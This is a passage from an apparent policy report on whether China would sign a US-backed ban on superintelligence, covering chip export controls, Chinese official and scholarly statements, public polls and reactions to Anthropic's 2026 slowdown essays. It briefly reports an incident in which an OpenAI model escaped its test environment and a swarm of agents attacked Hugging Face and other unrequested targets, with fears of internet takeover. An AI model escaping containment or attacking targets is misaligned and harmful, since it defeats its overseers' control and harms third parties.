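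The controls could also make China more willing to sign even if the United States doesn't offer to trade them away, because they reduce what China expects to gain from racing. If Chinese leaders expect to have a fraction of America's compute until 2030, they might prefer nobody building superintelligence to Americans building it first. Some supporters of tighter controls, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also think that a lead would give American companies time to work on safety.

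China's leaders may not think they are losing, however, when their companies' models are only months behind. If the controls did open a large gap, Washington would have more to lose from a ban. A president who has been told that America will win could see a ban as a favour to China.

Finally, export controls could make chips easier to count, which matters because MIRI's draft requires both countries to declare and monitor theirs. Licensing creates a record of who sold which chips to whom, and the November rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users. Belfield also proposes giving every advanced chip an identity number in a registry.

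But controls also give buyers a reason to hide chips, as the smuggling into China shows. They encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, whose sales don't appear in American licence records. Cottier and Bye put those sales at about 1.5 million chips of two main types by March 2026. Their study of Horinger shows that outsiders can learn a lot about such chips from satellite images, though not with the precision a treaty would need. Their 90% confidence interval for that one site runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, while MIRI's draft would require China to declare any cluster larger than sixteen.

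To use chips as leverage, Washington would also have to say what it wants from China. The licence conditions that Baker McKenzie lists for the H200 concern American supply, testing and customers, and none is a step China could take to make AI safer. China would have to believe the offer too. The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask how long a promise of chips would last. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, the president might be unable to promise Blackwell chips during the act's first 18 months unless Congress allows an exception.

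### What happened when Washington loosened the controls

Export controls may not be the main thing keeping China from cooperating on AI safety. Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China again in July 2025, and there is no public sign that China offered anything on AI safety in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and China had restricted.

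Less than two weeks later, China's premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and his government published a global action plan on AI governance. The plan was addressed to every country, so it was hardly a reply to the sale of one chip. China had made a similar proposal in October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its controls, and two weeks after that it signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. China has therefore made such proposals both after Washington loosened its controls and after it tightened them, which suggests that chip rules have little effect on their timing.

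The H20 deal is a poor test of what China would accept, because Washington doesn't seem to have asked for anything on AI safety. It allowed sales of the chip in exchange for magnets and 15% of the revenue. People who see the controls as leverage can fairly say that nobody has tried using them to get an agreement on AI. Those who see them as an obstacle can reply that the loosening was small, since the best chips remained banned, and that allowing one chip could not undo three years of distrust.

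China has tried to limit purchases even of chips that US export controls allow. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors" that would let someone track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied that it did. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and in September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another model that Nvidia had made for China.

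One of several plausible reasons for this is the fear of tracking, which the regulator linked to American lawmakers' calls for location features in exported chips. The AI Action Plan had recommended exploring such features a week before the summons. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the controls to prepare for a ban, because a feature that would help inspectors count chips under a treaty looks like espionage when one country installs it in chips it sells to the other.

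Another reason is that American officials had said publicly that they wanted China to remain dependent. Lutnick said in a television interview that the plan was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best chips. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting. Such statements gave the Chinese government, which already wanted self-reliance, more reason to steer buyers towards Huawei. Refusing American chips may also have been a bargaining tactic to show Washington that they were worth less than it thought.

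Chinese companies wanted the chips that Beijing refused, and Huawei couldn't make enough to replace them. Whatever its other motives, Beijing accepted slower progress in AI, at least for a time, to become less dependent on the United States. That choice is better evidence of its priorities than any complaint about containment, and it weakens the case for offering chips as a reward. Moonshot might gladly accept a deal for more Nvidia chips, but Beijing would decide whether to sign.

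In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs agents not to let in Nvidia's H200 chips, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch for some large companies. Beijing seems to be trying to import enough good chips to keep those companies competitive without ruining the market for Chinese ones. If so, an offer of better chips would still have some value to Beijing, but probably not enough to make it accept a ban on superintelligence that it otherwise opposed.

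### China's own export controls

China also restricts exports of some AI technologies. In August 2020 it added several to the list of technologies that companies need a government licence to export, including speech synthesis and systems that recommend content based on users' data. At the time, the first Trump administration was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The change meant that ByteDance could not hand over the app's recommendation algorithm without Beijing's approval.

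These controls also give Beijing something to trade, and a bargain might be simpler if each government could offer to relax its own restrictions. But Beijing has less to withhold in language models, because Chinese companies have published the weights of many of theirs. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies already work with these models. Export controls also apply only to what leaves the country, so they don't stop a Chinese company from training a more powerful model at home.

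## How do Chinese officials and scholars read American AI policy?

Chinese officials say that the United States uses national security as a pretext for holding back Chinese technology, whether through chip rules, threatened sanctions or accusations of theft. They say much less about the possibility of Americans building superintelligence first. Beijing could want a ban if it feared that outcome, but it could also distrust one if it believed that Washington wanted to keep China down.

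### What Xi Jinping has said

In April 2025 Xi spoke about AI to the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party. His remarks are public only in a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He said China needed breakthroughs in basic research to "win superiority" in AI. He wanted the country to admit where it was behind, rely on itself and concentrate on core technologies such as high-end chips.

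The summary does not mention the United States. But by then American rules had restricted China's chip supply for two and a half years, so Xi had an obvious reason to want Chinese chips.

In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a DigiChina forum published at Stanford University, specialists drew different conclusions from the summary of Xi's message. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote that Chinese leaders increasingly sensed that the United States intended to race to AGI, gain a decisive advantage over China and use it. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China expects to compete by putting AI to use across its economy and isn't racing to AGI. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the summary doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models.

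The summary supports Loke more than Triolo, since much of it is about industry, data, education and chips. But officials wrote it for publication, and a leader who feared American superintelligence might not want to say so publicly. Triolo may be right about what the leaders fear, but he is inferring it.

Xi spoke to a foreign audience in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the speech, which the government published in full as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked all countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Fortune (2026) linked this to American-led restrictions on technology, and Chinese ministries use the same phrase about chip rules. He also said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He named the United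 States only once, as the place where scholars first proposed the idea of AI.

Xi told the Politburo that China must win superiority in AI, and told foreign guests that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation". The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a country can want to lead and still object when others block it. But his remarks to the Politburo show that he accepts there is a contest, even if his diplomats say otherwise.

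### How the ministries reply to Washington

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. At the Chinese foreign ministry's regular press conference the next day, a reporter described it as a plan to cement American dominance and asked for comment. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied in two sentences that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI, and that the emphasis "should not be on confrontation and competition". He didn't mention the plan or the United States.

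Chinese officials were much harsher about American measures in 2026:

- In April, American officials accused China over the intellectual property of AI laboratories. Guo called the claims "utterly groundless" and told Washington to stop its "technological coercion", as reported in CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026).
- In July, after reports that Chinese companies might face sanctions for distilling American models, the commerce ministry called the threats "a typical form of AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).
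- In October, Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and resolute opposition" in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).
- On 17 November, two days before the American rule on overseas data centres took effect, Guo called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its own law in other countries. His remarks are in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

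The Chinese government responded most mildly to the most open American declaration of intent to dominate AI, and angrily to measures that deprived Chinese companies of chips or customers. This suggests that it cares more about American actions than American statements.

Timing could also explain it. The two governments held trade talks in Sweden within the week, as Guo confirmed at the foreign ministry's press conference on 29 July 2025. Washington had just allowed sales of the H20 again, and China was about to host a conference on the theme of global solidarity in AI, so a public row would have been inconvenient. It is also easier for Beijing to ask Washington to withdraw a chip rule than a slogan.

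In its July 2026 statement, the commerce ministry also disputed the facts, arguing that Chinese companies release their models very soon after comparable American ones, that some Chinese models already lead, and that many American companies distil Chinese models too. It added that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

Officials did not threaten to walk away from talks on AI in any of these replies. The commerce ministry asked for more dialogue on AI in its July statement, and in November it still hoped to settle differences through consultation. Both ministries complained that the November rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed, but neither said the rule made an agreement on AI impossible. People who argue that chip controls would stop China from signing a ban go further than Chinese officials did in these replies.

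### What the recurring phrases mean

Officials use the same few ideas again and again, and each tends to go with a particular kind of American act:

- They speak of containment or suppression when Washington restricts chips.
- Hegemony means that a powerful country decides what others may do. The commerce ministry used the word for the threatened sanctions over distillation.
- Complaints about monopoly concern control of the supply chain. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced the day after Washington tightened its chip controls in October 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".
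- Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one country can gain only what another loses. Chinese officials object to it when Americans talk about winning the AI race.
- The equal right to development is their answer to export controls. Under the 2023 initiative, all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". In September 2025 the foreign ministry added that governing AI must not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations".

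The right to development may be the hardest of these to reconcile with a ban. In November 2025 China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, named it as one of four "red lines" that the United States must not cross, alongside Taiwan, China's political system, and democracy and human rights (McCarthy, *China warns Taiwan and human rights remain among its 'red lines'*). Even a ban that bound both countries equally would limit development. MIRI's draft would also deny chips to countries that don't join, which is close to what the 2023 initiative condemns as "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI".

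Pakistan, one of China's partners, has already made a version of this objection. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Beijing could easily say the same about a ban that Washington had designed alone, but less easily about one that China had helped to write and that gave it a veto over decisions, as MIRI's draft would.

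### Xie Feng's "iron curtain"

In an interview that Newsweek published on 30 September 2026, days after Xi visited Washington, Xie urged Americans not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI. According to ChinaTechNews's *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), he wanted the two countries to compete like runners who keep catching up with one another, not like wrestlers, one of whom has to lose. He proposed that they "jointly install guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race".

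The steps Xie described were more modest than the word "brakes" suggests. The two governments would work together to prevent misuse of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither step would stop anyone from training a more powerful model.

Xie also argued that openness makes AI safer. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open model to defend itself. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council his team had first tried closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Open models can therefore be useful in an emergency, though they would also make a ban harder to enforce.

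Xie used similar language for Chinese readers. A week before the interview, he wrote in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the two countries must not put up another "silicon curtain", let alone start an AI version of "Star Wars", the nickname for President Reagan's missile-defence programme (reported in TMTPost, 2026). In June, according to Sina (2026), Xie had told American businesspeople that companies and countries shouldn't treat AI as land to grab.

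This consistency is some evidence that Xie wasn't only saying what Americans wanted to hear. It isn't strong evidence, because the essay appeared on the day Xi arrived in the United States, and Xie probably expected American officials to see it.

### State media and scholars

State media mostly repeat the ministries and add commentary. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" or dominated by rivalry. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) presented her remarks as a response to Western media hype. It also quoted the Chinese economist Liu Gang, who said that Chinese and American companies still cooperate on models, robotics and research.

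Liu's point about companies is fair, but the hype isn't only Western, since Xi had told the Politburo to win superiority in AI. Mao's sentence would also apply to China, which is a major country too. She was probably speaking mainly to countries that have no frontier AI companies.

Liang Zheng, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared the Chinese and American AI action plans in a Xinhua column, *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang, 2025). He counted 20 uses of "global" in the Chinese plan and 21 of words such as "cooperation" and "exchange". He highlighted the American plan's passages on stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation, countering other countries' influence in international bodies, and persuading allies to copy export controls, and concluded that "the geopolitical undertones are unmistakable."

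The passages support Liang, though counting friendly words in a diplomatic document proves very little. His view of governance is more relevant to a ban. He wrote that "the ultimate goal of AI governance is development", which leaves little room for an agreement to stop some development altogether. But he also thought that AI was fast approaching a "technological singularity", meaning progress that nobody can control or reverse, and that this demanded urgent global cooperation. He evidently doesn't think that American hostility makes cooperation pointless.

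Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, is less accusatory. In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao (2025) argued that Trump and Biden both aimed to keep America's technological lead and win the global competition, but that Trump's methods differed. They included removing regulations, building data centres at "wartime speed" and using tariffs to bring chip factories home. She attributed much of this to the "tech right", a movement of conservative entrepreneurs and investors who want free markets and few rules.

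Xiao's account suggests a motive other than hostility to China, because American companies would want light regulation even if China had no AI industry. That might make American policy look less threatening to Beijing. It could also make an American offer of a ban less believable, since the people she describes would have to restrain the industry many of them came from.

Liang and Xiao both wrote in English for foreign readers, and Xinhua is unlikely to publish a column that strays far from official policy. Their articles show which arguments Chinese scholars make in public, but the scholars may be blunter in private about what they think Washington wants.

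### The institutions China offers instead

China announced its own framework for governing AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. The initiative calls for countries to have equal rights, share AI knowledge, release technology as open source and test systems according to how risky they are.

Three days after the White House released its plan, China published its own, the foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most of its thirteen actions are about spreading AI, for example by building data centres and clean power, sharing data, supporting open-source communities and helping poorer countries. Only one is mainly about safety, and it calls for risk assessments, testing, research into making AI easier to understand, and shared information about threats and emergencies. The plan sets no limit on how capable an AI system may be.

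China also proposed an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the foreign ministry's press conference on 17 July. Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy joined. The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

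Chinese officials present WAICO as a complement to the United Nations, whose secretary-general attended the signing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, described WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She thought the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, but wanted to see a broader range of members before calling it a success. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, pointed out that WAICO isn't aimed at Washington. Most countries have no frontier AI company, so a promise that nobody will shut them out may appeal to them.

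If Schaefer is right, China's strategy resembles the American one. The White House wants allies to adopt American chips, models and standards, and China is making a competing offer to many of the countries that the United States might leave out.

WAICO in its present form couldn't administer a ban, because the United States isn't a member and the organisation exists largely to spread AI. It wouldn't necessarily obstruct one, since China could still provide training courses and weather warnings with existing models. But Beijing would have to explain to its partners why it now supported a cap on model training after promising them equal rights to develop AI.

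### What surveys of the Chinese public show

Polls find that most Chinese people distrust the United States. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports a survey that the Council and the Carter Center carried out between April and June 2025. In the survey, 17% of respondents called the United States a friend of China and 83% said it was not. No other country in the survey scored lower.

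The Carter Center also runs a regular poll, China Pulse, with Emory University. China Pulse's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports that average feeling towards the United States fell from 37 to 34 on a scale of 0 to 100 in the second half of 2025. The researchers surveyed 1,428 people in July and August and 2,506 between late October and 1 January, according to the Carter Center's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors*.

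Washington loosened some chip controls during those months, so chip policy probably didn't cause the fall. Trade seems to matter more. *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that 73% of respondents in the same poll saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, and that 80% of those people agreed that American influence on trade and economics was a source of the threat. That comes to about 58% of all respondents.

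The *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found that respondents supported economic cooperation with the United States even though they believed it was trying to contain China's development. The CISS survey for 2024 had a similar result, and its respondents directed their negative feelings at the American government rather than at ordinary Americans. But accepting a ban on superintelligence would be a much bigger concession than trading with the United States, because a ban would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres.

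Respondents may also have given answers they thought were safe. In The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025), the researchers behind the Chicago Council poll warned that self-censorship and fear of monitoring had probably influenced some results. Respondents had named Russia and North Korea as China's closest friends, which one of the researchers, Yawei Liu, said "counters common sense in China". Respondents' answers about the United States may be skewed for the same reasons.

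None of these figures is about AI, and the public wouldn't decide whether China signed a ban. The polls suggest that Chinese leaders would have to explain to the public why they had accepted an American proposal, but they could probably do that because the government controls the news.

### How much do official statements reveal?

Official statements are a poor guide to how strongly Chinese leaders believe what they say. On 17 November 2026, the foreign and commerce ministries both accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in trade with other countries. The ministries were following an agreed line, so their statements don't count as two independent opinions.

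The tone also changes with the diplomatic calendar, as it would if the government were bargaining. Guo was mild in July 2025, when trade talks were about to start. Xie was friendly in September 2026, around the time of a visit in which, according to Roytburg, looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests. Both ministries were angry again in November, when Washington tightened the controls.

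However, the complaint has hardly changed since 2023, and it fits how Beijing has behaved. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying American chips even though this slowed the companies' work on AI. The officials probably do believe that Washington wants to hold China back and that relying on American technology is dangerous.

There is much less evidence for the view, implied by Triolo's account, that Chinese leaders expect the United States to build superintelligence and use it against them. Loke observed in 2025 that after ChatGPT's release the Chinese government had worked on market reform and wider access to compute and data, rather than putting its main resources behind a few companies chosen to build AGI. A government that expected an American superintelligence soon would probably have done more. But AI has advanced a great deal since Loke wrote, and Chinese leaders may have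 become more worried without saying so.

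## How did China respond when American AI leaders called for a slowdown?

The United States has never offered China a ban on superintelligence. The closest precedent is from September to December 2026, when the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slowdown in frontier development and Chinese officials, scholars and state media responded.

### What Amodei asked for

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, began the exchange on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable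 swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone how to control dangerous ones. With today's models, he wrote, researchers could use even an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
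- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei also wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. A country could carry out his whole plan and still build superintelligence, only later and with more testing. His plan would therefore require much less of China than a ban would.

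Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

### Why the plan came with chip restrictions

Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (quoted in ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). In the same essay, he urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smugglers and prevent Chinese companies from using data centres abroad (reported in Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

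Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. He thought that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI in ways that American companies were carefully preventing. He also thought that if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

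The two halves of Amodei's essay are more consistent than they seem. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise China would overtake them. If Chinese companies are six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, American companies could slow down by six months in total before the Chinese caught up. Amodei hoped for a year or two, so he needed either a bigger lead, which chip restrictions could provide, or for China to slow down too.

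This also explains why he wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", a phrase that The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes from the essay. Jake Sullivan had used almost the same words about chips in 2022.

In a May 2026 post describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic had already argued for leverage over China. In one scenario, the United States has tightened export controls and defended its advantage in compute. Anthropic thought American efforts to engage China on safety were most likely to succeed in this scenario. From Beijing's perspective, however, the plan would weaken China first so that Americans could slow down comfortably.

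A Western freelance policy adviser argued in a letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The letter cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but acknowledged that the study wasn't about political leaders.

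Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that the same AI would obey the Chinese state. He also thinks Chinese leaders might respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting against Taiwan or trying to disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent.

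Amodei may have had little choice about how he presented his plan, even though the presentation made it harder for Beijing to accept. He was also writing for Americans who worry about losing to China, and a plan that ignored their worry would probably have failed in Washington. Three days after the essay appeared, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. Amodei himself told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", as Shultz (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

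### Beijing's first replies

The state-run newspaper Global Times replied first, in an editorial on Sunday 13 September. Its editors wrote that the essay appeared to be about global AI security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and in essence a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

The next day a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, about the essay. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He added that everyone should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

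In his reported remarks, Guo objected to how Amodei had talked about China but did not address the proposal itself, mention chips, or say whether China would slow down. He had reason to be mild, because Xi was due to meet Trump ten days later with AI on the agenda. Guo had also been mild before the trade talks of July 2025.

The commerce ministry may have been harsher. Stan reported that it called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But the ministry was also responding to a document from a few days before the essay, in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. ABC News, carrying an Associated Press story, reported that the ministry rejected that accusation and complained of an American "monopoly of the AI industry". The remark about hegemony could also have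 been about the accusation, so it is weak evidence of what the ministry thought of a slowdown.

Global Times also gathered three researchers, whose comments Stan summarised:

- Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He said that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while asking for limits on chips, computing power and models to slow China down.
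- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.
- Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as settling national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

Liu's comment helps explain why Beijing took one businessman's essay so seriously. If Anthropic is part of American national power, its chief executive more or less speaks for the United States, even when the president disagrees with him.

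Xiang's complaint bears most directly on a ban, and analysts outside the Chinese system shared it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a chokepoint over its technology. If Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

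People in China's AI industry had said similar things before the essay. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that export controls and the American list of restricted buyers had replaced tariffs as the main grievance. Several people argued that limits on compute can undermine safety. As a goodwill gesture, people most often asked Washington to take Chinese companies off the list, which they thought would require little sacrifice.

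Experts had also suggested a less contentious agenda at a Hong Kong forum in November 2025, where the speakers included Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University. The Star's *Why US should adopt 'Chinese approach' in AI* (2025) reported their suggestion that limits on military uses of AI and work on global governance could make it easier for the two countries to talk. These measures don't require China to accept a permanent American lead, but they wouldn't prevent anyone from building superintelligence either.

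### Is slowing down also containment?

Within days, Chinese commentators had extended the accusation from Amodei to nearly everyone in the American debate. Trump had dismissed people who warn about AI as "very negative forces" and repeated that whoever wins AI wins. Johnson opposed a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but said it was important to stay ahead of China. On 16 September, the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that Chinese experts thought both camps shared the aim of containing China and keeping America's technological hegemony.

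Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that leaders who find it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. He predicted that "no company will actually slow down", because each wants its rivals to slow down while it keeps going. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade thought the companies needed a face-saving excuse, since their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

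Taken literally, the experts' claim leaves Americans with no acceptable position, because both speeding up and slowing down count as containment. Washington therefore can't learn from the accusation what China would accept. Chinese commentators could make the same accusation even if the American government offered a ban and lifted every chip restriction.

The suspicion about motives is more reasonable, and some Americans share it. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its commercial rivals and preparing to go public. A universal slowdown could preserve its lead. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself, which is an argument for government regulation rather than for continuing AI development at full speed.

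Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that Americans were so worried about China catching up that they risked pushing safety and long-term dangers aside. He said a winner-takes-all approach could leave the major powers without the basic coordination and safeguards they need. American supporters of a slowdown hold a similar view.

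But Xin also said that AI governance must not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". That objection would still apply if export controls ended, because MIRI's draft treaty would favour whichever country had the better models when it was signed. If that country were the United States, China would be agreeing to stay behind.

How much a freeze would disadvantage China depends on how far it trails the United States. Qi cites the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. If Chinese leaders believe that figure, they would expect a freeze to leave their best models only slightly behind, though China would still have far less compute to run its models on.

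### Common ground on the risks

The Chinese government was raising some of the same concerns. In the week after Amodei's essay, it published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks by frontier models and recursive self-improvement. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International, which drew on a report in The Guardian. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also recently called for the country to build up its system for managing AI security risks faster.

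China can share the worry and still reject the proposed remedy. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in the same report that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. He described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing wouldn't put at risk after spending years narrowing the gap. If Su is right, the difficulty goes beyond the chip restrictions in Amodei's essay, because any ban would require China to give up part of that capability.

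Some analysts also consider the export controls a slowdown that Washington has already forced on China. On that view, Amodei was asking American companies to start slowing down but asking the Chinese to slow down again, because the United States had been trying to slow them since 2022.

### The American labs slow down a little

On 30 November Amodei and Altman each published another essay saying that his company had slowed its own work. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. It wanted time to better protect its model weights, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed internal development "at a real competitive cost", and he argued for more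 coordination between the leading labs.

Ma's prediction in September that no company would slow down was therefore wrong, or at least too strong. He could fairly reply that six weeks is a small part of the year or two Amodei had said was needed, and that fixing security problems benefits Anthropic whatever China does. Chinese observers also can't easily check how fast either company would otherwise have moved.

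*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made proposals mostly for American lawmakers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats were about to take control of Congress and had joined calls for an AI bill. Amodei suggested building such a law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Faisal, Amodei also wanted a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could deploy new capabilities, and an American safety body with the power to block unsafe jumps.

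The essay also showed that Amodei was far from supporting a ban. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei's position on China had hardly changed. He welcomed the White House's new hotline with Beijing for AI incidents and still wanted to coordinate on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so he was not offering to give up the controls in return for Chinese restraint. Eleven days earlier, the American rule on overseas data centres had taken effect, restricting the kind of remote access he had complained about in September. By the time the labs announced they had slowed down, Chinese companies faced tighter limits on compute than when he first asked for China's cooperation.

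### The Hong Kong forum

Two days after the essays appeared, Chinese AI scientists and policy scholars discussed them in Hong Kong at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore held jointly. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's reporting from the panels.

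"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national committee that advises on AI strategy. He thought regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy and shouldn't hold back progress over one concern or another. If there had to be restrictions, he wanted them aimed at AI that might rewrite its own goals or exceed its original design limits.

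Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation as a model, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and he wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

Regulating AI like aviation could be stricter than Gong's words about market forces suggest, because an aviation authority can ground an aircraft until its maker shows that it is safe. But aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. Supporters of a ban think humanity might not survive its first accident with superintelligence, and so might have no chance to learn from it.

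Neither Kanchwala nor Faisal reports any of the speakers complaining about chip controls. In September, Chinese critics had said Amodei wanted to contain China, but the reasons Gao and Gong gave in December would apply equally to a slowdown proposed by any country. They may also have had the controls in mind, since the November rule was less than two weeks old. But if "development is paramount" is a reason in its own right, a friendlier American policy wouldn't remove it.

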